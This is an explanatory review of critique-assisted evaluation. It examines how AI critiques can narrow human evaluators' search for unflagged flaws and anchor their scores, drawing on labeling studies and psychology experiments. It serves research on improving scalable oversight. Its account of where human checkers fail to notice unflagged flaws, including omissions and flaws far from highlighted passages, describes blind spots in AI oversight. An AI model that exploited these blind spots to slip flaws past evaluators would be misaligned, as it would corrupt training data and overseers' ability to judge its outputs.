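# How AI Critiques Affect What Evaluators Check and How They Score

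## How can a critique change what an evaluator looks at and what score they give?

In critique-assisted evaluation, a person (the evaluator) judges an AI system's output with the help of a critique, a written comment that points out flaws and is usually produced by a second AI. Researchers developed the method for answers, computer programs and summaries that one person struggles to check alone, and versions of it now appear in code review and scientific peer review. The critique is meant to help evaluators catch more flaws, but they may check little beyond the problems it lists and settle on a score close to the one it suggests.

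In a typical round, someone asks an AI model for, say, a Python function, and the model writes one. A critic, which is a second model or another copy of the same one, reads the request and the function and writes a critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which quotes passages from an answer and comments on each. The evaluator reads the function and the critique, then submits a list of flaws, a score, or both. In some set-ups, the form already contains the critic's comments, and the evaluator keeps, deletes, edits or adds to them. Developers can then report the judgement as a test result or use it to train a model, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a "reward model" learns to predict people's ratings, and the developers adjust the AI until its outputs earn high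 predicted ratings.

Small biases in ratings matter more when the ratings are used to train a model. An evaluator who overlooks flaws at random adds noise, which mostly averages out over thousands of ratings. But if many evaluators read critiques from the same critic and all overlook the same kinds of flaw, the reward model learns not to penalize those flaws. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critics in their own method may remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent new ones.

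Critiques can help because checking a stated flaw is often easier than finding it, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study of summaries. For example, CriticGPT commented on a function that was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked this by testing whether the file's path began with those characters. A programmer can easily miss the flaw, but once someone points out that a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass, confirming it takes seconds.

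Some experimental evidence supports this. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave exam questions to 32 graduates. Some answered a question directly, some judged a pair of other people's answers, and some judged a pair of those judgements. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the three stages, while the time per question stayed at around 15 minutes. Part of that gain comes from pooling several people's work, since a majority vote among five direct answers reached 82%. The questions were also multiple choice, so participants only had to pick the right option. An evaluator who has to identify everything wrong with a long answer has a different task, and being able to confirm stated flaws quickly doesn't help them find the unstated ones.

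### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a critique lists four problems in an answer. One of them is not really a problem, and the list leaves out other flaws.

The evaluator may accept the false criticism, as people readily do when the source is a machine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe with simulated software that sometimes warned against a safe medicine. The students left the safe medicine out in 64% of those scenarios, compared with 7% of the scenarios in which the software gave no warnings.

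The evaluator may also miss flaws that are not on the list more often than they would have without the list. This effect is called attention narrowing. Flaws that the critique mentions are *flagged*, and flaws that it omits are *unflagged*.

A critique may also change the evaluator's score. Critiques often include a verdict, which is an overall judgement given as a number, a label or a summary sentence. Score anchoring is a shift of the evaluator's score towards that verdict beyond what the critique's information justifies. This definition excludes justified shifts, since a critique that reveals a real and serious flaw ought to lower the score. A critique can also omit the verdict. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose that AI critiques of scientific papers carry no score, and that human supervisors record their disagreements and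 any important omissions before forming a judgement.

This section covers only attention narrowing and score anchoring. Both could occur even if every sentence in a critique is true, so making the critic more accurate would not obviously prevent either. Accepting a false criticism is also a serious error, but it comes from a wrong statement in the critique. A more accurate critic makes fewer such statements, and an evaluator can check each one against the output.

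A critique's effect on what an evaluator checks and its effect on the score need separate evidence, because either can occur without the other. An evaluator could search the whole answer and find every flaw, yet still give a score close to the critique's verdict. Another could look only at the flaws the critique lists, but ignore its verdict and score the answer fairly on those flaws.

Three terms from psychology recur in the research:

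- Anchoring is the pull of a value that a person sees early, such as a first suggestion, on the estimate they make later.
- Automation bias is the habit of letting an automated cue stand in for one's own careful searching and checking.
- Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to discount information that conflicts with it.

These terms do not correspond exactly to the effects above. Lyell and colleagues count both following a wrong alert and missing a problem because no alert appeared for it as automation bias. A finding of "automation bias" may therefore mean that evaluators accepted false criticisms, that their attention narrowed, or both. Researchers do sometimes study the biases separately. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with trained pathology experts, tested automation bias and anchoring as distinct effects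 and found a measurable anchoring effect from AI recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists anchoring on a first suggestion and favouring confirming information as two different mental shortcuts. But very few studies examine these biases in scalable oversight, where people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *Confirmation Bias*. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring fields such as medicine.

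### Measuring attention narrowing

The definition compares the same flaw under two conditions:

> Attention narrowing = P(find an unflagged flaw, no critique) − P(find the same flaw, critique shown)

A value of zero means that the critique did not affect the evaluator's own search, and a positive value means that it made the search worse. The value can also be negative if the critique improved the search, for example by showing people what kind of mistake to look for or by saving them time that they then spend on the rest of the answer.

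To estimate the two probabilities, an experimenter needs to know about flaws that the evaluators missed, which is why many studies use flaws planted in the output. Because an evaluator's first review of an answer would influence a second, the experimenter has to assign the critique at random across evaluators or outputs.

The comparison must be for the same flaw because critics may well flag the easy flaws and leave the hard ones unflagged. Suppose unaided evaluators find the flagged flaws with probability 0.6 and the unflagged ones with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.4. If evaluators with the critique also find the unflagged flaws with probability 0.2, the critique hasn't reduced their attention to those flaws. Someone who compares 0.2 with the average of 0.4 will wrongly report a large loss of attention, because the unflagged flaws were already harder to find.

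The prescribing experiment comes close to measuring attention narrowing directly. Each scenario contained one medicine that would harm the patient. With no alerts, the students missed the harmful medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. When the software warned about a different, safe medicine but not about the harmful one, they missed the harmful one in 77.8%. The chance of finding the error fell from 0.51 to 0.22, so attention narrowing was about 0.29.

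That is a large effect, and it appeared even though Lyell and colleagues had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always double-check. But it does not transfer directly to critiques. In the scenarios without alerts, the students knew that nothing was checking their work, and the instructions pointed them to the drug reference. Some of the drop may therefore come from trusting the alerts to catch every error, and some from time and thought spent on the false warning. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, and it did not test the case of most interest here, an unflagged error next to a *correct* warning about something else.

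### Why the total number of flaws is the wrong measure

Simply counting the flaws people find with and without a critique can hide a drop in how many unflagged flaws they find. In an invented example, an answer has 10 flaws, and an unaided evaluator finds each with probability 0.4, or 4 on average. A critic flags 5 of the 10. The evaluator accepts 90% of the flagged flaws and finds each unflagged one with probability 0.2. The average total rises to 5.5, but the evaluator now finds an average of 1 of the 5 unflagged flaws instead of 2.

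| Flaws found, on average | No critique | Critique shown |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 5 flagged | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Among the 5 unflagged | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The total rises by more than a third, while the number of flaws the evaluator finds outside the list falls by half. Attention narrowing is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which the total doesn't show. Even an evaluator who only checked the listed flaws would report 4.5, which is still more than 4. Any false criticisms the evaluator accepted would raise the count further unless someone checked each item.

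The numbers are plausible. Students in the prescribing experiment overrode a correct alert in 8.3% of scenarios, so they accepted roughly nine in ten. For unaided finding, 0.4 may be a little generous. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The figure of 0.2 for unflagged flaws has to come from experiments on critiques.

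A critique can also lower a score either by revealing flaws or by anchoring the evaluator to its verdict. Suppose the evaluator starts from 10 points and takes off one for each flaw found. If the average score drops from 6 to 4.5 once the critique appears, none of that drop is anchoring, because the evaluator knows about more flaws. If the critique ends with a verdict of 2 out of 10 and the evaluator gives 3.5 instead of 4.5, the extra point is anchoring. Researchers who study advice often express such shifts as a "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A review can change even when its score stays the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes that two peer reviews can reach similar overall scores through entirely different criticisms.

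### Whether the review got better

In the ten-flaw example, the critique led the evaluator to catch 2.5 more of the flagged flaws and 1 fewer of the unflagged ones. This improves the review if all flaws are equally serious, but makes it worse if the unflagged flaws are on average more than 2.5 times as serious as the flagged ones.

In another hypothetical case, an answer has one flaw serious enough that it should fail regardless of its merits. An unaided evaluator catches the flaw with probability 0.4. With a critique, the probability is 0.9 if the critic flagged the flaw and 0.2 if not. If the critic flags it with probability *q*, the evaluator's overall chance of catching it is 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.4 only when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. With the rates from the prescribing experiment, the break-even point is about 41%.

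In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. If fatal errors are as easy to catch as the rest, the best system is well above both thresholds and the worst is just above the lower one.

Other results on that assumption conflict. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, reports that AI reviews recovered most of the human reviewers' comments, especially those the humans rated more severe, and rarely missed a fatal one, though they also raised many non-issues. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which studies instruction files for AI coding agents, reports nearly the opposite. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8%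 of the humans', while missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI comments and 24.6% of the human ones. When three AI reviewers examined the changes from scratch, the best of them reproduced only 3.9% of 1,912 human concerns that experts had validated. The scoring was strict and some validated concerns may have been minor, but 3.9% is still far below 29%. The material probably explains part of the difference. Errors in a technical paper can be judged by standards that a model knows, but whether an instruction belongs in a project's file depends on what that project needs.

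AI critics seem weakest at catching omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were passages he had deleted from a paper. For flaws like these, *q* is close to zero, so narrowing the evaluator's attention has no offsetting benefit. The physicians in the study of patient messages caught omissions about as often as they caught other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats that comparison with AI judges as indicative only, since the task and the texts differed. If the comparison holds up, attention narrowing does the most damage when content is missing, because the evaluator's own search could find omissions that the critic could not.

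## Why would a list of flagged problems stop people from finding others?

A critique leaves the unflagged flaws in the output, so if evaluators find fewer of them, they must be searching differently. Psychologists have produced similar losses in experiments where people estimated the causes of a breakdown, searched images, followed arrows or recalled lists of words. None of these experiments involved AI critiques, so they suggest possible mechanisms but not the size of any effect on critique readers. A simpler explanation is that evaluators choose to search less because they assume, perhaps reasonably, that the critic has already looked.

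### Whole categories missing from the list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge an incomplete list of things that could go wrong. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and theirs covered why a car might not start. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a version that left out three of the branches.

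People who see the shorter tree should assign all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics who see the full tree assign 40 of 100 cases to the three branches that the shorter tree omits, and 8 to "all other problems". With the shorter tree, they should assign all 48 to "all other problems". If they assign only 20, they have wrongly spread the other 28 over the branches they can see. Fischhoff and his co-authors found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing.

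If critiques work the same way, evaluators will mostly miss flaws of kinds the critique never mentions. Someone who reads five comments about a report's statistics may not think to check whether its sources exist. They are less likely to miss an unflagged statistical error, because the comments remind them to think about statistics. Adding "check for any other problems" to the critique might not help much, since the shorter tree had a branch for other problems and people still underestimated it.

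An evaluator who underestimates what else could be wrong has less reason to look for it, but it is an assumption that they will search less. The mechanics in the experiment estimated how common various causes were and were not asked to find the fault in a car.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) again describes people giving too little probability to "all other problems", and tests three explanations. Causes left off the tree may not come to mind. People may assign them to a branch they can see, because the boundaries between branches are vague. Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust is part of the cause, a critique from a reputable critic would narrow the search more than the same critique from an unknown one.

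*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. Similarly, a critic that splits one flaw into two comments could make that flaw seem more serious, which would change the evaluator's score without making them search less for other flaws.

### After the first find

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an X-ray makes them more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought a doctor who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, review over 50 years of this work and prefer the name "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. They report that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological reading error. The misses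 also occur outside medicine, among university students who look for the letter T among shapes like the letter L.

The classic radiology experiment compares two copies of the same chest X-ray. Both contain a real lesion, and the researchers add a simulated nodule to one. If radiologists detect the lesion less well in the copy with the nodule, the nodule must be the cause. A study of attention narrowing needs this kind of comparison, in which the flaw to be found stays the same.

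Adamo and colleagues calculated a set of results in four ways and found that the size of the effect depended on the comparison. When researchers compared second targets with single targets in general, the standardized effect (Cohen's *d*, the difference in units of standard deviation) was as high as 1.63. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the "second" targets were already harder. Using matched displays reduced the effect to 1.50, and a method that estimates the expected rate from the two-target displays alone gave 0.95. There was still an effect, but much of the largest estimate came from how researchers had selected the trials.

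The original explanation, that people stop searching early, has mixed support. In one experiment, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. In another, radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities, but they had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. Eye-tracking of the letter task showed that people rarely stopped right after finding the first target. But people who gave up sooner after finding a first target missed more second targets, and people who expected a second target searched longer.

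Many misses happen while people are still searching. In one X-ray study, the radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In the letter task, the figure was about half. An evaluator could likewise read a faulty sentence without noticing the fault, so a record of someone scrolling through the whole answer would not prove that they had checked it.

One proposed reason is that the first target occupies attention or working memory. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* links the misses to a lapse when a second target appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Evaluators take far longer than that to read a comment and check it, so the lapse probably matters little for critiques. Memory load is a more plausible explanation. When experimenters removed the first target from the display as soon as someone had found it, people missed fewer second targets. If the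 same is true of text, hiding each comment once the evaluator has dealt with it should reduce attention narrowing.

Another proposal is that finding one target prepares people to look for more of the same. Researchers tested this in a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 different target objects. People missed second targets more often when they differed from the first in colour or category, and least often when the two were identical, such as two pistols. They still missed some identical ones, so differences between targets can't explain every miss. In *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, Adamo and Schmidt (2024) build on this idea by proposing that the first target becomes a template for what to search for next. A reviewer who has just confirmed a missing null check might then spot other missing null checks but overlook a privacy leak.

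These findings may not fully apply to critiques, because searchers in the experiments usually found the first target themselves. An evaluator receives it from the critic and only has to confirm it, which may take less effort and leave more attention for the rest. In the closest test, software marked suspicious areas on chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues report that the marks made no difference to subsequent search misses, though they also point to a later study that complicates this result. The researchers had hoped the marks would help, but the result is mildly reassuring for critiques because the marks did not make the misses worse.

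Radiologists in some later studies also reported fewer abnormalities that weren't there. They had become more reluctant to report anything, so part of the drop in detection came from caution. An experiment on critiques should therefore count false reports as well as missed flaws. If evaluators who see a critique add fewer comments of every sort, they may be noticing just as much but deciding their doubts aren't worth writing down.

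### Attention drawn to the marked place

A critique that quotes a passage or highlights a line also directs the evaluator's attention there. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) examined the drawbacks of such pointers in an experiment for the US Army. Sixteen people, eight of them Army personnel, searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. Arrows on a simulated helmet display pointed to every tank and half of the land mines, but never to a soldier.

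Occasionally the terrain also contained a nuclear device, placed within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and gave it higher contrast so that it would stand out.

Participants found land mines much faster when an arrow pointed to them, and about as accurately as without one. But when the nuclear device appeared near a tank marked by an arrow, they reported it in only 53% of trials, compared with 72% when it appeared near an unmarked soldier.

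The difference of 19 percentage points looks like attention narrowing, but the design inflates it. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object. Because the arrow led people to the tank quickly, some of them may have reported it before they noticed the device. They might have found the device a few seconds later if the trial had continued, and an evaluator who has confirmed a flagged flaw can keep reading. The tank itself could also explain part of the difference, since arrows always accompanied tanks and never soldiers. Land mines appeared both with and without arrows and would have made a cleaner comparison, but the device never appeared alongside one.

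Other evidence also suggests this but is inconclusive. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists missed more second abnormalities when an injected dye made parts of the image stand out. The researchers suspected that the bright areas had drawn attention away from the dim ones. At least one later experiment, which used augmented-reality cues, found only a trend towards missing an important target that had no cue. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* reports that people made fewer errors on the faintest targets when yellow boxes were drawn around all 24 items in a display. The boxes seem to help by getting people to look at items they would otherwise skip. If so, when only some items have boxes, people would miss more of the others because they look at them less.

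If this mechanism applies to critiques, evaluators should usually notice a flaw two lines below a highlighted passage but be more likely to miss one on an unmarked page, whatever kind of flaw it is. The Army experiment can't confirm this effect of distance, because the device was always close to another target. Participants who reported the device were faster when it was near a tank with an arrow, which suggests that the arrow brought them to the right area sooner. Some participants evidently still missed the device when it was near such a tank.

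### Recalling less of the rest

Evaluators also search their memories. They may try to recall a doubt they had on first reading, or the mistakes they know are common in this sort of output. Reading part of a list can make the rest harder to remember, an effect called part-list cueing.

Slamecka discovered the effect in 1968. According to Lehmer's dissertation on the subject, Slamecka expected that seeing some words from a memorized list would help people recall the others, because the words would be linked in memory. In his first experiment, people given half of the words as hints recalled fewer of the remaining words than people given no hints.

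Many researchers have since replicated the result. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments in which one group received hints and another did not. On average, the hints lowered recall of the other words by 0.55 standard deviations. In experiments that tested the same people with and without hints, the reduction was 0.45, but publication bias probably exaggerates this second figure. It fell to 0.36 after a statistical correction for missing studies, and the average in 13 unpublished samples was 0.18. Still, around 85% of the published samples in both types of experiment showed a loss.

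The effect is strongest when people recall the list soon after learning it. It shrinks with longer gaps and can reverse, possibly because the hints then help people remember the situation in which they learned the words. Neither the number of hints nor the time allowed for recall, which ranged from under half a minute to ten minutes, made a clear difference.

An evaluator who reads an answer, forms a few doubts and opens the critique a minute later is in a similar position to Slamecka's participants. The critique could make them forget a doubt they haven't written down. But evaluators can reread the answer, whereas people in a memory experiment can't look at the list again, so evaluators should forget less.

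The evidence is less consistent for general knowledge, which evaluators draw on to think of common mistakes. Pepe and colleagues cite one study in which naming some US states did not impair recall of the others, and another in which it did. Across categories such as planets, Pixar films and recent presidents, partial lists hurt recall in some cases and helped in others. One study found a loss only when the hints came from the same category as the items people were trying to recall. If critiques work the same way, listing three security flaws should make it harder to think of a fourth but no harder to think of formatting errors, whereas the fault-tree and baggage experiments suggest the reverse.

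Researchers disagree about why the hints impair recall. One explanation is that they disrupt the order in which a person would have gone through the list. If so, recall should return to normal once the hints are gone, and in some experiments it did. In others it did not, which fits the view that reading the hints suppresses the memory of the remaining items. It is therefore unclear whether an evaluator who closes the critique and thinks again would remember any doubts they forgot while reading it.

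### Searching less on purpose

When a competent critic doesn't flag a flaw, that is evidence the flaw is absent, so an evaluator with limited time may be right to look elsewhere or stop. The explanations above all leave this out and treat missed flaws as a failure of attention, judgement or memory.

Suppose that a certain kind of flaw is present in an output with probability *p*, and that the critic flags it with probability *s* when it is there. Assume for now that the critic never raises a false alarm. There are then two ways for the critic to say nothing about the flaw. Either the flaw is absent, which has probability 1 − *p*, or it is present and the critic missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*). Together these add up to 1 − *ps*, so:

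> P(flaw present | critic silent) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose 30% of outputs contain a certain flaw. If the critic catches 80% of these cases, an output it doesn't flag for the flaw still has a 0.06/0.76, or about 8%, chance of containing it. If the critic catches only 20%, the chance is 0.24/0.94, or about 26%, barely below the original 30%.

Whether to search also depends on how long the search takes. Suppose a thorough check takes 10 minutes and always finds the flaw, while a missed flaw takes 60 minutes to repair later. The check is worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is above one in six, or about 17%. The evaluator should therefore check when there is no critique or when the critic that catches 20% is silent, but skip the check when the critic that catches 80% is silent. In this example, a critic's silence justifies skipping the check only if the critic catches more than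 about 53% of such flaws.

False alarms make silence less informative. If the critic wrongly flags the flaw in a fraction *f* of the outputs that don't contain it, the probability that the flaw is present after silence becomes *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, this is about 11%, compared with 8% without false alarms. When *s* and *f* are equal, the evaluator learns nothing from silence because it is equally likely with or without the flaw.

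Some evidence suggests that people adjust their search in this way. The searchers who kept going after a first find were those who expected another target. In *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing*, Addleman and Störmer (2026) report that how much a cue helps people depends on how informative it is, and that knowing what a target looks like helps more than knowing what the distractors look like. A critic's silence is closer to knowing about distractors, since it only indicates where flaws are unlikely to be. Evaluators might therefore use silence less than the formula recommends.

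The harder problem is that the inference only works if the evaluator knows *s* for the kind of flaw in question, and they can learn almost nothing about *s* from critiques. Checking whether the flagged flaws are real measures how often the critic is right when it comments, not the share of flaws it catches. A critic that catches 20% of flaws and never raises a false alarm will look perfect to an evaluator who checks every comment but doesn't notice the flaws it missed.

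An average catch rate can mislead too, since AI critics seem to be worse at catching omissions than other errors. Suppose 30% of papers have a certain kind of omission, and an evaluator assumes the critic catches it 71% of the time, the rate the best system achieved in Litvak's test. If the critic doesn't flag the omission in a paper, the evaluator will conclude that the risk has dropped to 11%. But if the critic never catches that kind of omission, the risk is still 30%.

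Evaluators should be more cautious about assuming that unflagged flaws are absent for two other reasons. A critic that lists only its most important points will leave out minor flaws, so *s* is lower for those. Flaws also often occur together, so a serious flagged flaw can be a reason to search more. If the critique reveals careless work, the evaluator should raise their estimate of *p* for everything else. With *p* at 0.5 instead of 0.3, a flaw that goes unflagged by a critic that catches 80% still has about a 17% chance of being present, which is roughly the point at which the 10-minute check becomes worthwhile again.

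Whether an evaluator can safely stop searching also depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who only has to accept or reject an answer loses nothing by stopping once a critique has correctly identified a fatal flaw, but listing every flaw requires them to keep looking. Evaluators may also have different incentives from the people who use their ratings. A labeler paid per answer gains from finishing early, so searching less could be rational for them even if the missed flaws result in bad training data for the developer who trains a model on the ratings.

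### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could separate these explanations by planting unflagged flaws that vary in type and in distance from the flagged ones, and by giving some evaluators a tight deadline. The table shows what each explanation seems to predict. Most of these predictions are extrapolated from images and word lists to written critiques. More than one mechanism could also operate at once.

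Deliberate saving of effort is the easiest explanation to test directly. The experimenter would give evaluators the same critique but truthfully tell some of them that the critic often misses a certain kind of flaw. If the warned evaluators then find those flaws as often as people without a critique, they had been relying on the critic to report them. If they still miss those flaws, attention or memory is the more likely cause. The warning also brings that kind of flaw to mind, so a second group without a critique should get the same reminder to look for it.

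| Explanation | Type of unflagged flaw most at risk | Location most at risk | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing categories go unnoticed | Different from the flagged flaws | Near and far alike | Loss remains even with ample time |
| Search ends early | Same and different alike | Parts not yet read when the evaluator stops | Larger loss |
| First find becomes a template | Different from the flagged flaws | Near and far alike | No clear prediction |
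| Flagged flaw takes up working memory | Same and different alike | Parts read while the flagged flaw is still in mind, often near it | Probably larger loss |
| Markers draw attention | Same and different alike | Far from the flag | Larger loss |
| List impairs recall | Same as the flagged flaws | Near and far alike | Little change |
| Evaluator saves effort | Any type the evaluator believes the critic catches well | Parts the critic appears to have checked | Larger loss, because time is scarcer |

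## What did evaluators do with critiques in AI labeling studies?

In two OpenAI experiments, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024, paid labelers reviewed AI outputs with the help of AI critiques. In both, labelers reported more flaws when they had a critique. Neither experiment shows how often they found flaws the critic missed, so it is unclear whether the critiques narrowed their attention. Labelers also gave the summaries lower ratings when they had critiques. Those ratings may have been more accurate, or the critic's complaints may have biased labelers against the summaries.

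### Reviewing summaries with a list of comments

Saunders and colleagues gave each labeler a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. The labeler listed as many different criticisms of the summary as they could think of, marked how severe each one was, and rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Half the labelers did this alone, and the other half also saw up to eight comments from a critic model. The comments were sorted by a "helpfulness score", the model's estimate of how likely a person is to find the comment valid and useful. Labelers could click a button to copy a comment into their list and then edit it.

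Each question had three summaries: one by the critic model, an honest one by a person, and a misleading one by the same person, who hid a flaw in it and recorded the flaw. Six labelers reviewed the summaries for each question. Two reviewed each summary, one with critiques and one without, and no labeler reviewed a text they had seen before.

Two details of the setup could have encouraged labelers to rely on the critic. OpenAI told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so someone with eight comments could look up those eight points and skip the rest. The researchers also made the critic comment on every summary, even a perfect one, so labelers with its help always saw complaints. However, labelers had no time limit, and the instructions asked them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

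| | No critique | Critique shown |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found (misleading summaries) | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel criticisms per misleading summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid (misleading summaries) | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries with at least one criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |

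Labelers who saw AI critiques listed about 50% more criticisms. Most of the extra ones were minor, but major and critical ones increased too. Comments about missing content increased the most, even though AI critics seem weakest at catching omissions in other settings. This may be because a critic reviewing a summary can compare it with the full passage, while a critic reviewing a research paper can't see deleted paragraphs.

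The planted flaws are the best evidence that the critiques helped. The people who had hidden the flaws checked whether labelers found them, so labelers could not raise the number found by accepting false criticisms. The gap of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be chance. Labelers with critiques were also about as accurate as those without, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries accepted nearly the same share of criticisms from both groups.

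The "novel" criticisms seem to be those that went beyond the planted flaw. They rose from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, but this increase of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. Even a clear increase would not show that labelers had kept looking for flaws on their own, because the figure includes comments they took from the critic.

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the comments they adopted, but they didn't adopt every comment they saw. In an earlier test, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary with no comments, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. These totals would have been several times higher if they had adopted most of the comments. They seem to have adopted about one comment per summary on average and rejected or ignored the rest.

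### Did labelers search less for themselves?

Saunders and colleagues found that assisted labelers adopted about as many of the critic's comments as unassisted labelers wrote in total. For every 100 criticisms from unassisted labelers, assisted labelers submitted about 150, of which roughly 100 came from the critic and 50 were their own. Assisted labelers therefore wrote about half as many criticisms themselves. This is a rough estimate, since adopting 80 or 120 comments instead of 100 would leave 70 or 30 of their own.

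The paper also prints the reviews for ten randomly chosen questions. By a simple count, the 30 unassisted reviews contain 34 criticisms. The 30 assisted reviews contain 44, of which labelers wrote 6 from scratch. The number written from scratch therefore fell by much more than half, but the researchers drew these examples only from questions where every assisted labeler had adopted at least one comment.

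One explanation is that labelers searched less. They may have checked the list, adopted a comment or two and moved on. The other is that the critic's list included flaws they would have found anyway, and clicking a button was easier than typing. Suppose labelers would have written 100 criticisms without the list, and 50 of those were on it. They would adopt those 50, write the other 50 themselves, and adopt another 50 they would have missed. The total is again 150, with 100 adopted and 50 self-written, even though the labelers searched as much as they would have without the list.

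This second explanation requires the critic to make many of the same criticisms as the labelers. That is plausible here because the critic learned from critiques written by the same pool of labelers. Saunders and colleagues thought the critic was unlikely to make criticisms that no labeler would have written. With a newer critic that finds different flaws than its human readers do, a similar fall in self-written criticisms would be stronger evidence that people had searched less.

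In one printed example, the summary describes the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. The misleading version wrongly says that the interior ministry prevents offences by judges. The unassisted labeler missed this error but reported that the summary left out some duties of each body. The assisted labeler adopted a comment about the judges and reported nothing else. This could be attention narrowing, but two different people wrote these reviews, and the assisted labeler may just have been less thorough.

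The time labelers spent doesn't settle the question either. In the earlier test, they spent 6.3 minutes per summary whether they saw no comments or eight. Checking eight comments takes time, so labelers who saw them must have spent less time on something else, either searching or typing. When the researchers also highlighted the relevant quotes for each comment, labelers finished a little under a minute faster and found the same number of flaws.

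The planted flaws could give a better answer, because each misleading summary had one reviewer with critiques and one without. An analyst could compare how often the two groups found the planted flaw in summaries where none of the critic's comments mentioned it. That would measure attention narrowing, as defined earlier, on the same flaws for both groups. Saunders and colleagues do not report this comparison.

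Assisted labelers found 45% of the planted flaws overall, which fits either explanation. Suppose labelers accept 90% of the comments that correctly identify a planted flaw. If the critic flagged 30% of the planted flaws, assisted labelers must have found about 26% of the unflagged ones to reach 45% overall. That is almost the same as the 27% that unassisted labelers found among all planted flaws. But if the critic flagged 40%, assisted labelers found only 15% of the rest. Some of the difference between 27% and 15% could be because the unflagged flaws were harder to find.

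OpenAI released the data, including the comments labelers saw, the criticisms they adopted or wrote, their ratings and the planted flaws. The missing analysis may therefore be possible, though someone would have to judge whether any comment on each summary covered the planted flaw. The published standard errors suggest a small sample of 80 to 100 misleading summaries. If the critic missed the flaw in 70% of those, the comparison would have a standard error of about 0.08. It could detect a loss as large as the 0.29 in the prescribing experiment, but probably not one of 0.1.

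### Why did the ratings fall?

The average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 when labelers had critiques. The critic gave no overall verdict on the summaries, and the helpfulness scores that labelers saw rated only the critiques. Any effect the critic had on the ratings must therefore have come from its criticisms.

Most of the fall in ratings seems to come from summaries that lost a perfect score. In the printed examples, every summary without a criticism received a 7. If that held throughout, unassisted labelers would have given a 7 to the 46% of summaries they did not criticize and an average of about 4.4 to the rest. With critiques, they would have given a 7 to 22% and an average of about 4.3 to the rest. So labelers with critiques criticized many more summaries, but rated the ones they criticized about as harshly as labelers without critiques did.

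That average is still a little suspicious. If an unassisted labeler finds nothing wrong with a summary, its flaws are probably minor, and it should get a 5 or 6 once someone points them out. Adding many such summaries to the criticized group should have raised the group's average, but it stayed about the same. The critic may have revealed serious flaws in those summaries, or further flaws in the ones labelers would have criticized anyway. Labelers may also have deducted too many points for minor flaws.

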